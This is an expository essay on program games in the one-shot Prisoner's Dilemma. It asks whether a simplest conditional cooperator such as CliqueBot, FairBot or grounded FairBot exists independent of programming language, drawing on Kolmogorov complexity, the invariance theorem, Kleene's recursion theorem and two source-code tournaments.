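# Is There a Simplest Conditional Cooperator? Kolmogorov Complexity and the Choice of Reference Machine

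## The question and the programs being compared

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the text of the other program and then chooses its player's move. Researchers have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because programs that can read each other can cooperate where ordinary players, on the standard analysis, cannot. Many different programs achieve this, but some cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two designers who cannot talk beforehand need some way to settle on compatible programs. They could both submit the simplest program that achieves cooperation. This works only if the same program is simplest for both designers, but the usual measure of simplicity is a program's length, which depends on the programming language.

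### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The underlying game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
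| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in early 1950; the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners.

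In the program game, one player submits a program *p* and the other a program *q*. The first player's move is *p*(*q*), the output of *p* when it reads *q*, and the second player's move is *q*(*p*). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching to another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that always defects, still form an equilibrium, but there are now others.

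The oldest example of a cooperative equilibrium uses a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates exactly when the opponent's text equals its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A player who switches to any other program, however small the change, meets defection and gets at most 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

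Several people found this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, and so did Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of computable functions. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, add that the BASIC version printed "Same Program" when its input was its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. The construction also appears in Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz then built a general theory on it. Because McAfee's and Howard's versions were in different languages, they would have defected against each other if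 paired.

The game needs a rule for programs that run forever. Tennenholtz works in a language without loops, so every program halts. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt against one another, and Oesterheld's 2022 note allows a convention under which a run that never ends counts as defection. The choice of rule matters little for CliqueBot but a lot for programs that run their opponents.

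### Three programs that cooperate with their copies

CliqueBot, FairBot and grounded FairBot represent three different ways of making cooperation conditional: compare texts, prove something about the opponent, or run the opponent. In one notation, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent = CliqueBot:
        return C
    return D

FairBot(opponent):
    if some proof of length at most k shows
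            that opponent(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    return D

GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Each program refers to itself by name, and the name stands for the program's full text. Some program games give every program a copy of its own source. In others, the designer can write a quine, a program that reconstructs its own text without receiving it as input. Quines exist in every general-purpose language, though their length varies.

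Two CliqueBots cooperate because the comparison succeeds, without any reasoning about behaviour. CliqueBot would cooperate with its copy even if a designer had no idea what the rest of the text did.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. One might expect such a proof to require a proof about a proof, and so on without end. No proof of bounded length could contain that regress, so both copies would defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why they cooperate instead. Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. Now let the statement be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If this statement has a proof, FairBot's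 search will find it and FairBot will cooperate, which makes the statement true. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. The search finds that proof, and both copies cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev from 2012.

As stated, the argument concerns a FairBot that searches for proofs without limit. That FairBot is not quite a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. The version above stops at proofs of length *k*, and the argument still holds for it if *k* is large enough, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem. The argument also depends on which move FairBot makes when it finds a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) observes that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look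 consistent at first, and that two copies cooperate because FairBot's rule is to cooperate when it finds a proof. If the rule is reversed, so that the program defects when it finds a proof of defection and otherwise cooperates, the same reasoning shows that two copies defect.

Grounded FairBot relies on simulation instead of proofs. If two programs always ran their opponent and copied its move, they would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with the first line of the listing, which makes the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies its move. When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program run cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. The expected number of runs in a chain is 1/ε, or 20 when ε is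 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The ε lets DefectBot sometimes exploit grounded FairBot. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. That exceeds the 3 available from cooperating only if ε is above 2/3, which is the upper limit on ε in Oesterheld's 2022 proposition that two grounded FairBots form an equilibrium.

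LaVictoire and colleagues describe McAfee's and Howard's program by three properties: it always returns an answer, it cooperates when it faces itself, and it never cooperates when the opponent defects. A slightly looser definition covers all three programs. A **conditional cooperator** is a program that halts, cooperates with a copy of itself, and defects (except perhaps with a small fixed probability) against programs that defect against it. The exception allows the definition to include grounded FairBot. The halting requirement assumes one of the conventions above, because grounded FairBot cannot finish running an opponent that never finishes.

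If a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and two copies of it cooperate with each other, then the two copies are in equilibrium. Each player gets 3. A player who switches to a program that defects against the other copy gets 1, and one who switches to a different program that cooperates gets at most 3, so neither can improve by switching.

The programs need different amounts of supporting code, although their listings look about equally long. CliqueBot needs its own text and a string comparison. FairBot's single condition requires a proof checker, the axioms of arithmetic and a formal description of how programs run. Grounded FairBot needs random numbers and a way to run another program, which some languages provide as a single short command and others don't provide at all. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a Python version of grounded FairBot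 whose logic takes two statements, but one of them calls the opponent and relies on Python's interpreter to run the opponent's code.

### Why the designers need a focal point

Two conditional cooperators, each an equilibrium with its own copy, may still defect against each other. Among the three programs, the outcomes are:

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | both cooperate | both defect | both defect, except that grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε |
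| **FairBot** | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| **Grounded FairBot** | as above, roles reversed | both cooperate | both cooperate |

The surprising pairing is FairBot with grounded FairBot, which cooperate even though neither designer had to anticipate the other's method. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this, again using Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if the statement that grounded FairBot cooperates is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable.

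Coordination gets hard with CliqueBot because there are endless ways to write the comparison, and each produces a different CliqueBot. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an added comment is enough to make two of them defect against each other. As an illustration (not a published model), if each designer picks at random among *n* CliqueBots that differ only in how they are written, the texts match with probability 1/*n*, so the expected payoff is 1 + 2/*n*. With a thousand versions, the payoff is 1.002, barely more than two DefectBots each get.

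In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld grants that people who can talk first have an easy solution, since one can propose a program text and the other can agree to submit it. He worries instead about designers who write independently, perhaps at different times, and about programs that do more than play a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

Even the outcome can differ between program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs arise in some program equilibrium if the players can reach them by mixing their moves independently and each player gets at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the game above, the secure level is 1. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, they get 1.5 and 3.5 on average. Both are above 1, so some pair of programs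 gives these unequal payoffs in equilibrium. Designers who want to cooperate therefore have to agree on equal terms as well as on a program text.

People often solve problems like this without communicating by choosing a focal point, an option that each person picks because they expect the other to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in 1960 with the example of two people who must meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. Many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station, which is a better place to meet only because it comes to mind for both.

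Could simplicity play the same role as the station? In an online forum discussion of a related program game, one commenter suggested that players narrow down the possible cooperation schemes with a prior over opponents, which would probably amount to picking the simplest scheme. Another commenter, discussing CliqueBots, saw no natural clique to pick. Both remarks were made in passing and without proof, but they disagree about something definite. The second commenter is wrong if every designer who looks for the simplest conditional cooperator arrives at the same program text. If designers with different habits arrive at different texts, simplicity helps them no more than choosing at random.

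A program game already comes with a language, since the players must submit something that the same computer can run. Tennenholtz assumes a programming language on which everyone has agreed. "Shortest in the agreed language" then has a definite meaning, and the designers could aim for that. But the answer differs for every contest and depends on what the language's inventors chose to abbreviate. It also doesn't help designers who don't know which language the other has in mind when judging simplicity. Van der Hoek and colleagues raised the general question of how the choice of programming language affects the outcomes that players can obtain, but set it aside.

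### What "shortest" measures

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer. For each machine *M*, there is a fixed text, called an interpreter, that can be placed in front of any program for *M* to make the universal machine behave as *M* would. Any general-purpose programming language defines a universal machine if we assume unlimited memory. The **reference machine** is the universal machine, or programming language, in which someone measures program length.

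Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a given reference machine. For a machine *U* and a string *x*, it is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program *p*. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. A string of a million letter *a*'s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. A change of reference machine alters K by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be large next to a program a few lines long.

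K measures how hard it is to print a given text. The designers have a different problem. They do not start with a text; they start with something they want a program to do, and look for the shortest program that does it. For a property Φ, such as being a conditional cooperator, the relevant quantity is

L_U(Φ) = min { |p| : p, run on U with the opponent's text as input, has Φ }.

The designers also need the program itself, not only its length. If several programs tie for shortest, they need a tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, that is as obvious to both of them as the idea of choosing the shortest program was.

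The two quantities can differ greatly. Adding a comment of a million *a*'s to CliqueBot leaves it a conditional cooperator whose text has low Kolmogorov complexity, but makes the submission over a million characters long. A short program that prints the long one and runs the result doesn't necessarily close this gap, because it may not be a conditional cooperator, as a small example shows (again an illustration and not a published result). Let *p* be a long FairBot, and let *r* be a short wrapper that reconstructs *p* and runs it on the opponent. The opponent reads *r*, but *p* looks for proofs about how the opponent treats *p*. So an opponent that cooperates with the exact text *p* and defects against everything else gets *r* to cooperate, defects, and scores 4. A wrapped CliqueBot does even worse. It defects against its own copy, because it compares the copy's text, *r*, with *p*. In ordinary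 programming a compressed program is as good as the original, but here the opponent responds partly to the text, so the wrapper has to refer to itself to remain a conditional cooperator.

The property Φ is itself a choice, and it is easy to choose one that is too weak. For example, Φ might plausibly require only that a program cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against DefectBot. In an interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's text is an "a" and defects otherwise, and he remarks that there is no reason to submit it. This program passes both tests if its own fifth character is an "a" and DefectBot's is not. It needs no quine, proof search or interpreter, but anyone can exploit it with a defecting program whose fifth character is an "a". The shortest program that passes this weak test would most likely use a trick of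 this kind, and which trick would depend on how DefectBot is written in the chosen language.

The definition of a conditional cooperator rules out such tricks because it covers every opponent that defects, but it still leaves room for disagreement. LaVictoire and colleagues consider it a fault in FairBot that it cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, because FairBot gets 3 when it could get 4. They construct a stricter program, PrudentBot, that gets 4. Adding their preference to Φ would exclude both FairBot and grounded FairBot but not CliqueBot. Someone who cares about cooperating with differently written partners would instead want a Φ that excludes CliqueBot. This second preference is widespread and is the reason FairBot and grounded FairBot exist, but it has no agreed definition. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at his conference poster found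 it strange that nobody had turned this kind of robustness into a formal solution concept, and Oesterheld conceded that it remains an intuitive notion.

"The simplest cooperator" is undefined until we choose both a property and a reference machine. Designers could at least choose the property by definition, as above, using the same textbook. Choosing the machine is harder, because every universal machine can run every program and nothing identifies one machine as the right one.

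### Three strengths of answer

A language-independent answer could be more or less ambitious, and designers could do different things with it.

The most ambitious is **one winning program**, meaning that on every reasonable reference machine, the shortest conditional cooperator is a version of the same program. This would give strangers a focal point. But the same program has different text in Scheme and JavaScript, so "a version" has to mean a translation, and CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own. The designers would still have to submit matching texts, unless the winner cooperates with its own translations.

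A **stable ranking** means only that the shortest forms of CliqueBot, FairBot and grounded FairBot have the same order of length on every reasonable machine. A fourth program might be shorter than all three. Two designers who had each narrowed their options to these three could still pick the same kind of program by choosing the shortest, and if that were FairBot or grounded FairBot, they would not need to write it the same way.

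The weakest useful answer is a **stable class**, meaning that the shortest program may change from machine to machine but always belongs to some recognizable family. Whether this helps depends on whether members of the family cooperate with one another. FairBot and grounded FairBot do, so two designers lose nothing by choosing different members of a family like theirs, whereas two designers who choose different CliqueBots get 1 each.

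## What the invariance theorem guarantees for short programs

The usual reply to doubts about the choice of reference machine is the invariance theorem, which says that switching between two given reference machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) reports that Solomonoff (1964) came to this measure of complexity through induction, Kolmogorov (1965) through information and Chaitin (1966) through randomness. The theorem makes the choice of machine nearly irrelevant for long strings. But CliqueBot and grounded FairBot take only a few lines each, and the theorem allows the complexity of such short programs to depend almost entirely on the machine.

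### The theorem and its proof

Let U and V be universal machines. Then there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

To prove this, take a shortest program p that prints x on U, which has length K_U(x). Because V is universal, there is an interpreter for U, a fixed text v that makes V run the combined text vp as U would run p. So vp prints x on V and has length |v| + K_U(x). The shortest program for x on V can't be longer than this, so we can set c = |v|. The same interpreter works for every program, so c doesn't depend on x. Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction, with a constant d equal to the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U.

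For example, suppose someone writes a Scheme interpreter in 50,000 bits of JavaScript. Then every string's shortest JavaScript program is at most 50,000 bits longer than its shortest Scheme program.

V must also be able to detect where the interpreter ends and the program begins. Bédard numbers all the machines and puts the number of the desired machine in front of the program, in a code that marks its own end. The code is twice as long as the number in binary, plus one bit. So the constant in this version of the proof depends on the machine's position in the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary.

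Textbooks disagree slightly about which machines the theorem covers. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, distinguish two definitions. A machine is optimal, in Kolmogorov's sense, if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. It is universal, in Solomonoff's sense, if it has an interpreter prefix for every other machine. The proof above shows that every universal machine is optimal, but the converse is false. For a counterexample, we can take a universal machine, put 1 or 01 in front of each program to make its length even, and have the new machine accept only even-length programs. Complexities rise by at most 2 bits, so the new machine is still optimal. But no prefix can make it imitate a machine that accepts programs of every length, because many of those programs would have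 odd length once the prefix was added.

The difference between optimal and universal machines hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that agrees with it exactly on the complexity of every string. In a program game, however, optimality is too weak (this argument is an illustration, not a published result). It guarantees only that, for each opponent's text, some short program prints the right move, and the programs "print C" and "print D" already achieve that between them. The designers need one program that makes the right move against every opponent. The reference machines therefore have to be universal in Solomonoff's sense, so that adding an interpreter prefix to a program preserves its response to every input.

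### When a ranking survives a change of language

Suppose that a is simpler than b on U. When must a also be simpler than b on V? Moving from U to V adds at most c bits to the complexity of a, and moving back adds at most d bits to the complexity of b. So

K_V(a) ≤ K_U(a) + c, and K_V(b) ≥ K_U(b) − d.

If K_U(b) − K_U(a) is greater than c + d, a stays simpler on the other reference machine. If the gap is c + d or less, the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler there.

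A commenter in an online forum discussion gave a small example in which the order flips. Let the constant be 5 in both directions.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| **String s1** | 10 | 6 |
| **String s2** | 9 | 8 |

The complexity of s1 changes by 4 bits and that of s2 by 1, both within the limit of 5. These changes are enough to reverse their order, so s2 is simpler in the first language but s1 is simpler in the second. The theorem would guarantee the same order in both languages only if the gap in the first were more than 10 bits, and it is 1.

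Bauwens and colleagues collect some estimates of the constants between real programming languages. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he thought that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. Leonid Levin, who later proposed a specific machine, expected a few hundred bits, or perhaps several tens for the best version of his construction. Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful. They suggest constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, based on a rough analogy with 8-bit computers, where an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes.

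The table converts these estimates into the gap that would guarantee a ranking, assuming the constant is the same in both directions and each character takes 8 bits. It uses 50 for "several tens" and 300 for "hundreds".

| Estimate | Constant in each direction | Gap that guarantees a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Levin, best case | 50 bits | over 100 bits (about 13 characters) |
| Kolmogorov | 300 bits | over 600 bits (75 characters) |
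| Bauwens and colleagues | 10,000 to 100,000 bits | over 20,000 to 200,000 bits (2,500 to 25,000 characters) |

The pseudocode for CliqueBot given earlier has 79 characters, including spaces and line breaks, and the pseudocode for grounded FairBot has 104. The gap is 25 characters, or 200 bits, and 12 of those characters come from grounded FairBot's longer name. Pseudocode leaves out the quine and any other code a real language requires, so these counts indicate only the rough size of the gap. A gap of about that size guarantees the order of the two programs only under Levin's best case, not under the other two estimates.

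FairBot's place at the bottom of the ranking might be secure. If its supporting code took 5,000 characters, FairBot would be about 40,000 bits longer than the other two. That is more than the gap needed under both Kolmogorov's estimate and the low end of Bauwens and colleagues' range. But a language for logicians might have a built-in proof checker, and the interpreter constant for that language would then have to include the proof checker's length.

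Soklakov (2012), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, encountered the same difficulty in physics, where the fundamental laws are very simple. He points out that equations that hold up to a constant lose their significance when the complexities themselves are no larger than the error term, even though the error is bounded. The problem is worse for the designers' question, because the length of the shortest conditional cooperator, L_U(Φ), is one number for each language, and any two numbers differ by some constant. The invariance theorem is informative because a single constant covers infinitely many strings. The designers learn nothing from a constant of unspecified size when they have only one length to compare, or three.

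### A machine built around one program

Kolmogorov complexity can differ between reference machines by far more than the estimates for real languages suggest. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which s is the record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, the shortest program for s almost certainly has about a million bits. A second machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and if its program is 1 followed by a text y, it runs y as the ordinary machine would.

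The new machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program with a 1 added in front, but s now has a one-bit program. The invariance theorem still holds. Translating a program from the ordinary machine to the new one adds 1 bit, and translating back adds about a million, because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain s.

The same trick works for cooperators (the adaptation is an illustration and not a published result). Let B be an ordinary language, and write B(p, y) for the move that program p makes when it reads the opponent's text y. Pick any conditional cooperator q in B. In the new language N, the text 0 means q, and the text 1p means p:

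```
t(0)  = q
t(1p) = p
N(x, y) = B(t(x), t(y))
```

N translates the opponent's text as well as the player's own, so q receives text in the language it was written to read. If an opponent defects against 0 in the new language, its translation defects against q in the old one, so q defects too. Program 0 also cooperates with a copy of itself, because q does, so it is a conditional cooperator one bit long.

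If q is CliqueBot, it now has two encodings, 0 and 1q. Each reads the other as q, so they cooperate although their texts differ. This seems like a small improvement on the original, but it also means that no program in N can tell 0 from 1q, since it receives q as input either way. So N can print every string but can't compute every function of the opponent's text, and a critic could refuse to call it universal for this game.

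Swapping two names avoids the objection. Let s now be the renaming that swaps the texts 0 and q and leaves every other text alone, and define a language by V(x, y) = B(s(x), s(y)). Programs in V can tell any two texts apart. Every match has the same outcome as in B, except that q is now called 0 and the program formerly called 0 has the long name q. If q is CliqueBot in B, then in V the program 0 cooperates only with 0.

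For any conditional cooperator, we can choose a language in which it is the shortest, unless some program of at most one bit was already a conditional cooperator. CliqueBot is shortest in one language, FairBot in a second, grounded FairBot in a third, and a CliqueBot with a thousand pointless comments in a fourth. If every universal machine counts as reasonable, no program is shortest on all of them, and the ranking by length depends on the machine. The only class that always contains the shortest conditional cooperator is the class of all programs that can become the shortest, which includes nearly every conditional cooperator.

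### Self-recognition in every language

In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, changing the machine changes the programs that print a string x but not x itself. In a program game, the programs are also the inputs, so a new language changes which texts the players can submit, what each player reads and which text counts as a copy. Translating the code section by section doesn't preserve all of this, and two classical theorems about programming languages help to identify what it does preserve.

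Both theorems concern acceptable languages, meaning those that can express every computable function and whose programs can be translated mechanically to and from a standard language. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) notes that any reasonable general-purpose language qualifies unless someone specially constructs it not to.

Hartley Rogers proved that any two acceptable languages are isomorphic, meaning that a computable correspondence pairs each program in either language with exactly one program in the other, and the two compute the same function. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) describes translations between such languages as compiling. The theorem places no limit on how the lengths of paired programs compare. It also does not guarantee that a conditional cooperator's partner is a conditional cooperator, because the pairing preserves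 only the function computed. For example, a Scheme CliqueBot computes the function "cooperate if the input is this Scheme text". Its partner in JavaScript computes the same function, so it cooperates with the Scheme text and defects against its own copy.

Self-recognition does exist in every acceptable language, but for a different reason. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that for any computable task that uses a program's text, some program performs the task on its own text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists a self-recognizing program among its applications, and notes that the theorem gives even Turing machines a form of recursion, although their design has none. The proof in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) is short enough to carry out for CliqueBot:

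1. For any text x, let f(x) be the program "cooperate if the input is x, otherwise defect".
2. Let h(x) be the program that first runs x on the text x, and then runs the resulting output as a program on the actual input.
3. Let b be a program that reads x and prints f(h(x)).
4. Let e be h(b).

When e receives an opponent's text, it first runs b on b, which prints the program f(h(b)). This program is f(e), since h(b) is e. Then e runs f(e) on the opponent's text and cooperates exactly when that text is e, which makes e a CliqueBot even though we didn't give it its own source code.

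The survey stresses that the theorem gives e and f(e) the same behaviour but not the same text. Both cooperate only with the text e, so they compute the same function, but f(e) is longer because it contains all of e plus a comparison. In a program game, two copies of e cooperate, while two copies of f(e) defect because neither is e. If e meets f(e), then f(e) cooperates and e defects. So e is a conditional cooperator and f(e) isn't, which means no method that looks only at the functions programs compute can identify the conditional cooperators.

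Kleene's theorem also lets us properly translate a conditional cooperator p on U into one on V. Placing an interpreter in front of p fails for the same reason the wrapped CliqueBot did. Instead, we write a program r on V that reconstructs its own text and cooperates if the opponent's text matches. Otherwise, r composes a U-program that ignores its input and does whatever the opponent does against r. Then r runs p against this program and copies p's move. If the opponent defects against r, the composed program defects against p, so p defects and r does too. This yields a kind of invariance theorem for conditional cooperators (again an illustration, not a published result), but the constant must now cover the length of interpreters in both directions and of the code for self-reference.

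*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* compares the self-reference step to a transpiler that takes a program expecting its own source as an extra input and returns one that no longer needs it. If a language has a command that returns the running program's text, that command is enough for this step. Otherwise, the designer has to write out something like h and b. So every acceptable language has a shortest CliqueBot, and its length depends in part on whether the language has such a command. Another version of the theorem, for several programs that refer to one another, would let a designer build two different texts that recognize each other, but only if the same person, or two people in contact, wrote both.

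### Are such machines contrived?

It is hard to say what makes a machine contrived without relying on a language that we already prefer. The designers therefore can't easily justify ignoring machines like Müller's million-bit language, even though nobody would submit a program in it.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses strings of digits to show how simplicity depends on the choice of machine. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Neth calls machines that agree with this ordering "natural" and machines that reverse it "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. A language that takes "grue" as basic needs a longer expression for "green". Similarly, a gruesome machine has basic operations that make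 the program that switches from zeros to ones the shorter of the two. Neth argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, simplicity gives us no reason to prefer its predictions.

Requiring a reasonable machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine, and perhaps the reverse as well, only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) reject this rule for that reason in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

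The rule has a second problem with short cooperators, because the shorter a program is, the less contrived a machine has to be to favour it. The rule easily excludes Müller's machine, since any interpreter for that machine needs a million bits of coin tosses. But an interpreter for a language built around CliqueBot needs only CliqueBot and a few instructions for the translation. If CliqueBot takes about 630 bits, as its pseudocode does, the whole interpreter might take one or two thousand bits. By Bauwens and colleagues' analogy, interpreters between real languages take at least 10,000 bits. A limit strict enough to exclude the language built around CliqueBot would then exclude most real languages too.

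Real languages also include commands chosen to make particular programs shorter. If a designer expects programmers to sort lists often, they will include a sort command, and nobody calls the language contrived. A designer who expects programs to inspect each other might include a command that compares the opponent's text with the program's own, which would shorten CliqueBot, or one that runs the opponent, which would shorten grounded FairBot.

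In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Marcus Hutter called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem on his list, and probably the hardest. One approach he suggested was to specify several properties that a natural machine should have and show that some machine has them all. Müller instead tried to average over machines, weighted by how easily they imitate one another, but the average he needed doesn't exist.

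The designers might not need a natural machine, though. A famous one might be enough, as Grand Central Station was for people meeting in New York. If everyone who studied simplicity measured it on the same machine, "shortest" would have an agreed meaning. Bauwens and colleagues make a similar observation about strings. Once everyone agrees on a language, "x is simpler than y" has an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning. But although Levin proposed a specific machine and Chaitin proposed one based on a version of LISP, nobody else has made essential use of either, as far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell. John Tromp's more recent proposal uses combinatory logic, in which a universal program takes only 425 bits.

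### Do the differences fade with more data?

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction also reply that enough evidence outweighs the choice of machine, and in their own setting this is a good reply. A Solomonoff predictor sees the first part of a sequence and has to predict what comes next. It considers every program whose output begins with the observed part and gives a program of length n the weight 2^(−n), so programs that are short on the chosen machine count for more. Two predictors with different machines can start with very different expectations, but Neth explains why they converge. By the invariance theorem, each predictor gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. So neither rules out anything that the other allows, and a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that, with probability 1, their disagreement shrinks to zero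 as they see more of the sequence.

According to Leike and Hutter, when a sequence follows a deterministic rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching reference machines therefore changes the bound by at most a constant, which matters little over a long run of predictions.

The designers of one-shot cooperators make a single choice before seeing any data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that the machine matters for short sequences, because for any short beginning and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. It suggests addressing this by putting prior knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the sequence so that the predictor always works from a long text.

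If both designers did the same, they would take the whole literature on program games as given and ask for the shortest conditional cooperator relative to it. CliqueBot, FairBot and grounded FairBot all appear in that literature, so a program could specify any of them by pointing to the right passage. All three programs would then be extremely short, perhaps a few dozen bits each. But the constants in the invariance theorem would be no smaller, and the order of the three would depend on how the machine encodes pointers.

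Shared knowledge would help more if it included a long record of earlier designers' submissions. Two designers could then each predict the next submission, and their predictions would tend to agree whatever reference machines they used. They could cooperate by both submitting the program that others usually submit. But they would be relying on precedent, which would work equally well if the usual program were long and ugly.

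Even the convergence result has a gap, which is the main subject of Neth's paper. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's probabilities, so in practice they have to be replaced by a computable approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. An algorithm can construct such a sequence by choosing, at each step, the binary digit that the predictor rates less likely. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence and gives the whole of it probability zero. Two approximations may fail on different sequences, in which case one gives probability zero to something that the other allows, and the proof of convergence no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that in such cases at least one of the predictors must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the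 same evidence.

Choosing an action is harder still. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that uses Solomonoff-style weights over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that no invariance theorem holds for it. For any computable behaviour, they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI stick to that behaviour as long as it expects a reward above a small threshold ε. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that acts normally while the agent conforms and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. While the agent conforms, this environment produces the same observations as a normal one, so the observations never lower its weight relative to the normal one. The agent therefore never deviates and never gets the evidence that deviating would not end its rewards.

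The change of machine behind this result can be small in one direction. Leike and Hutter calculate that the altered machine can run the original machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for a threshold ε of one in a thousand. An agent with many chances to act could escape by exploring occasionally, and Leike and Hutter discuss variants of AIXI that do so. A designer who submits one program to a one-shot game cannot do this. They can run as many practice matches as they like beforehand, but the designer needs to know which program someone else considers simplest, and the matches only show how the programs play.

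## Cooperators written for two tournaments, in Scheme and in JavaScript

At least two public contests have asked people to write programs that read each other's source code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alex Mennen ran one in Scheme on an online forum in 2013, and Isaac King later ran one in JavaScript on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Each contest fixed a language and an interface, meaning the information and commands that a program can use without including them in its own text. Each contest is therefore a reference machine on which we can measure a program's length in characters. CliqueBot is shorter than grounded FairBot in both contests, but a modest change to King's interface would make grounded FairBot the shorter program there.

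### What each contest supplied

Each of Mennen's contestants submitted one Scheme function, which took the opponent's program as its only input and had ten seconds to answer C or D. Each program played every other program once. If a program gave no valid answer, its player scored as a cooperator would and the opponent scored as if it had met a defector, so failing to answer was never an advantage. Programs could not open files, so one that needed its own text had to be a quine or carry a pattern to match against. They could use random numbers and `eval`, which runs a program held as data.

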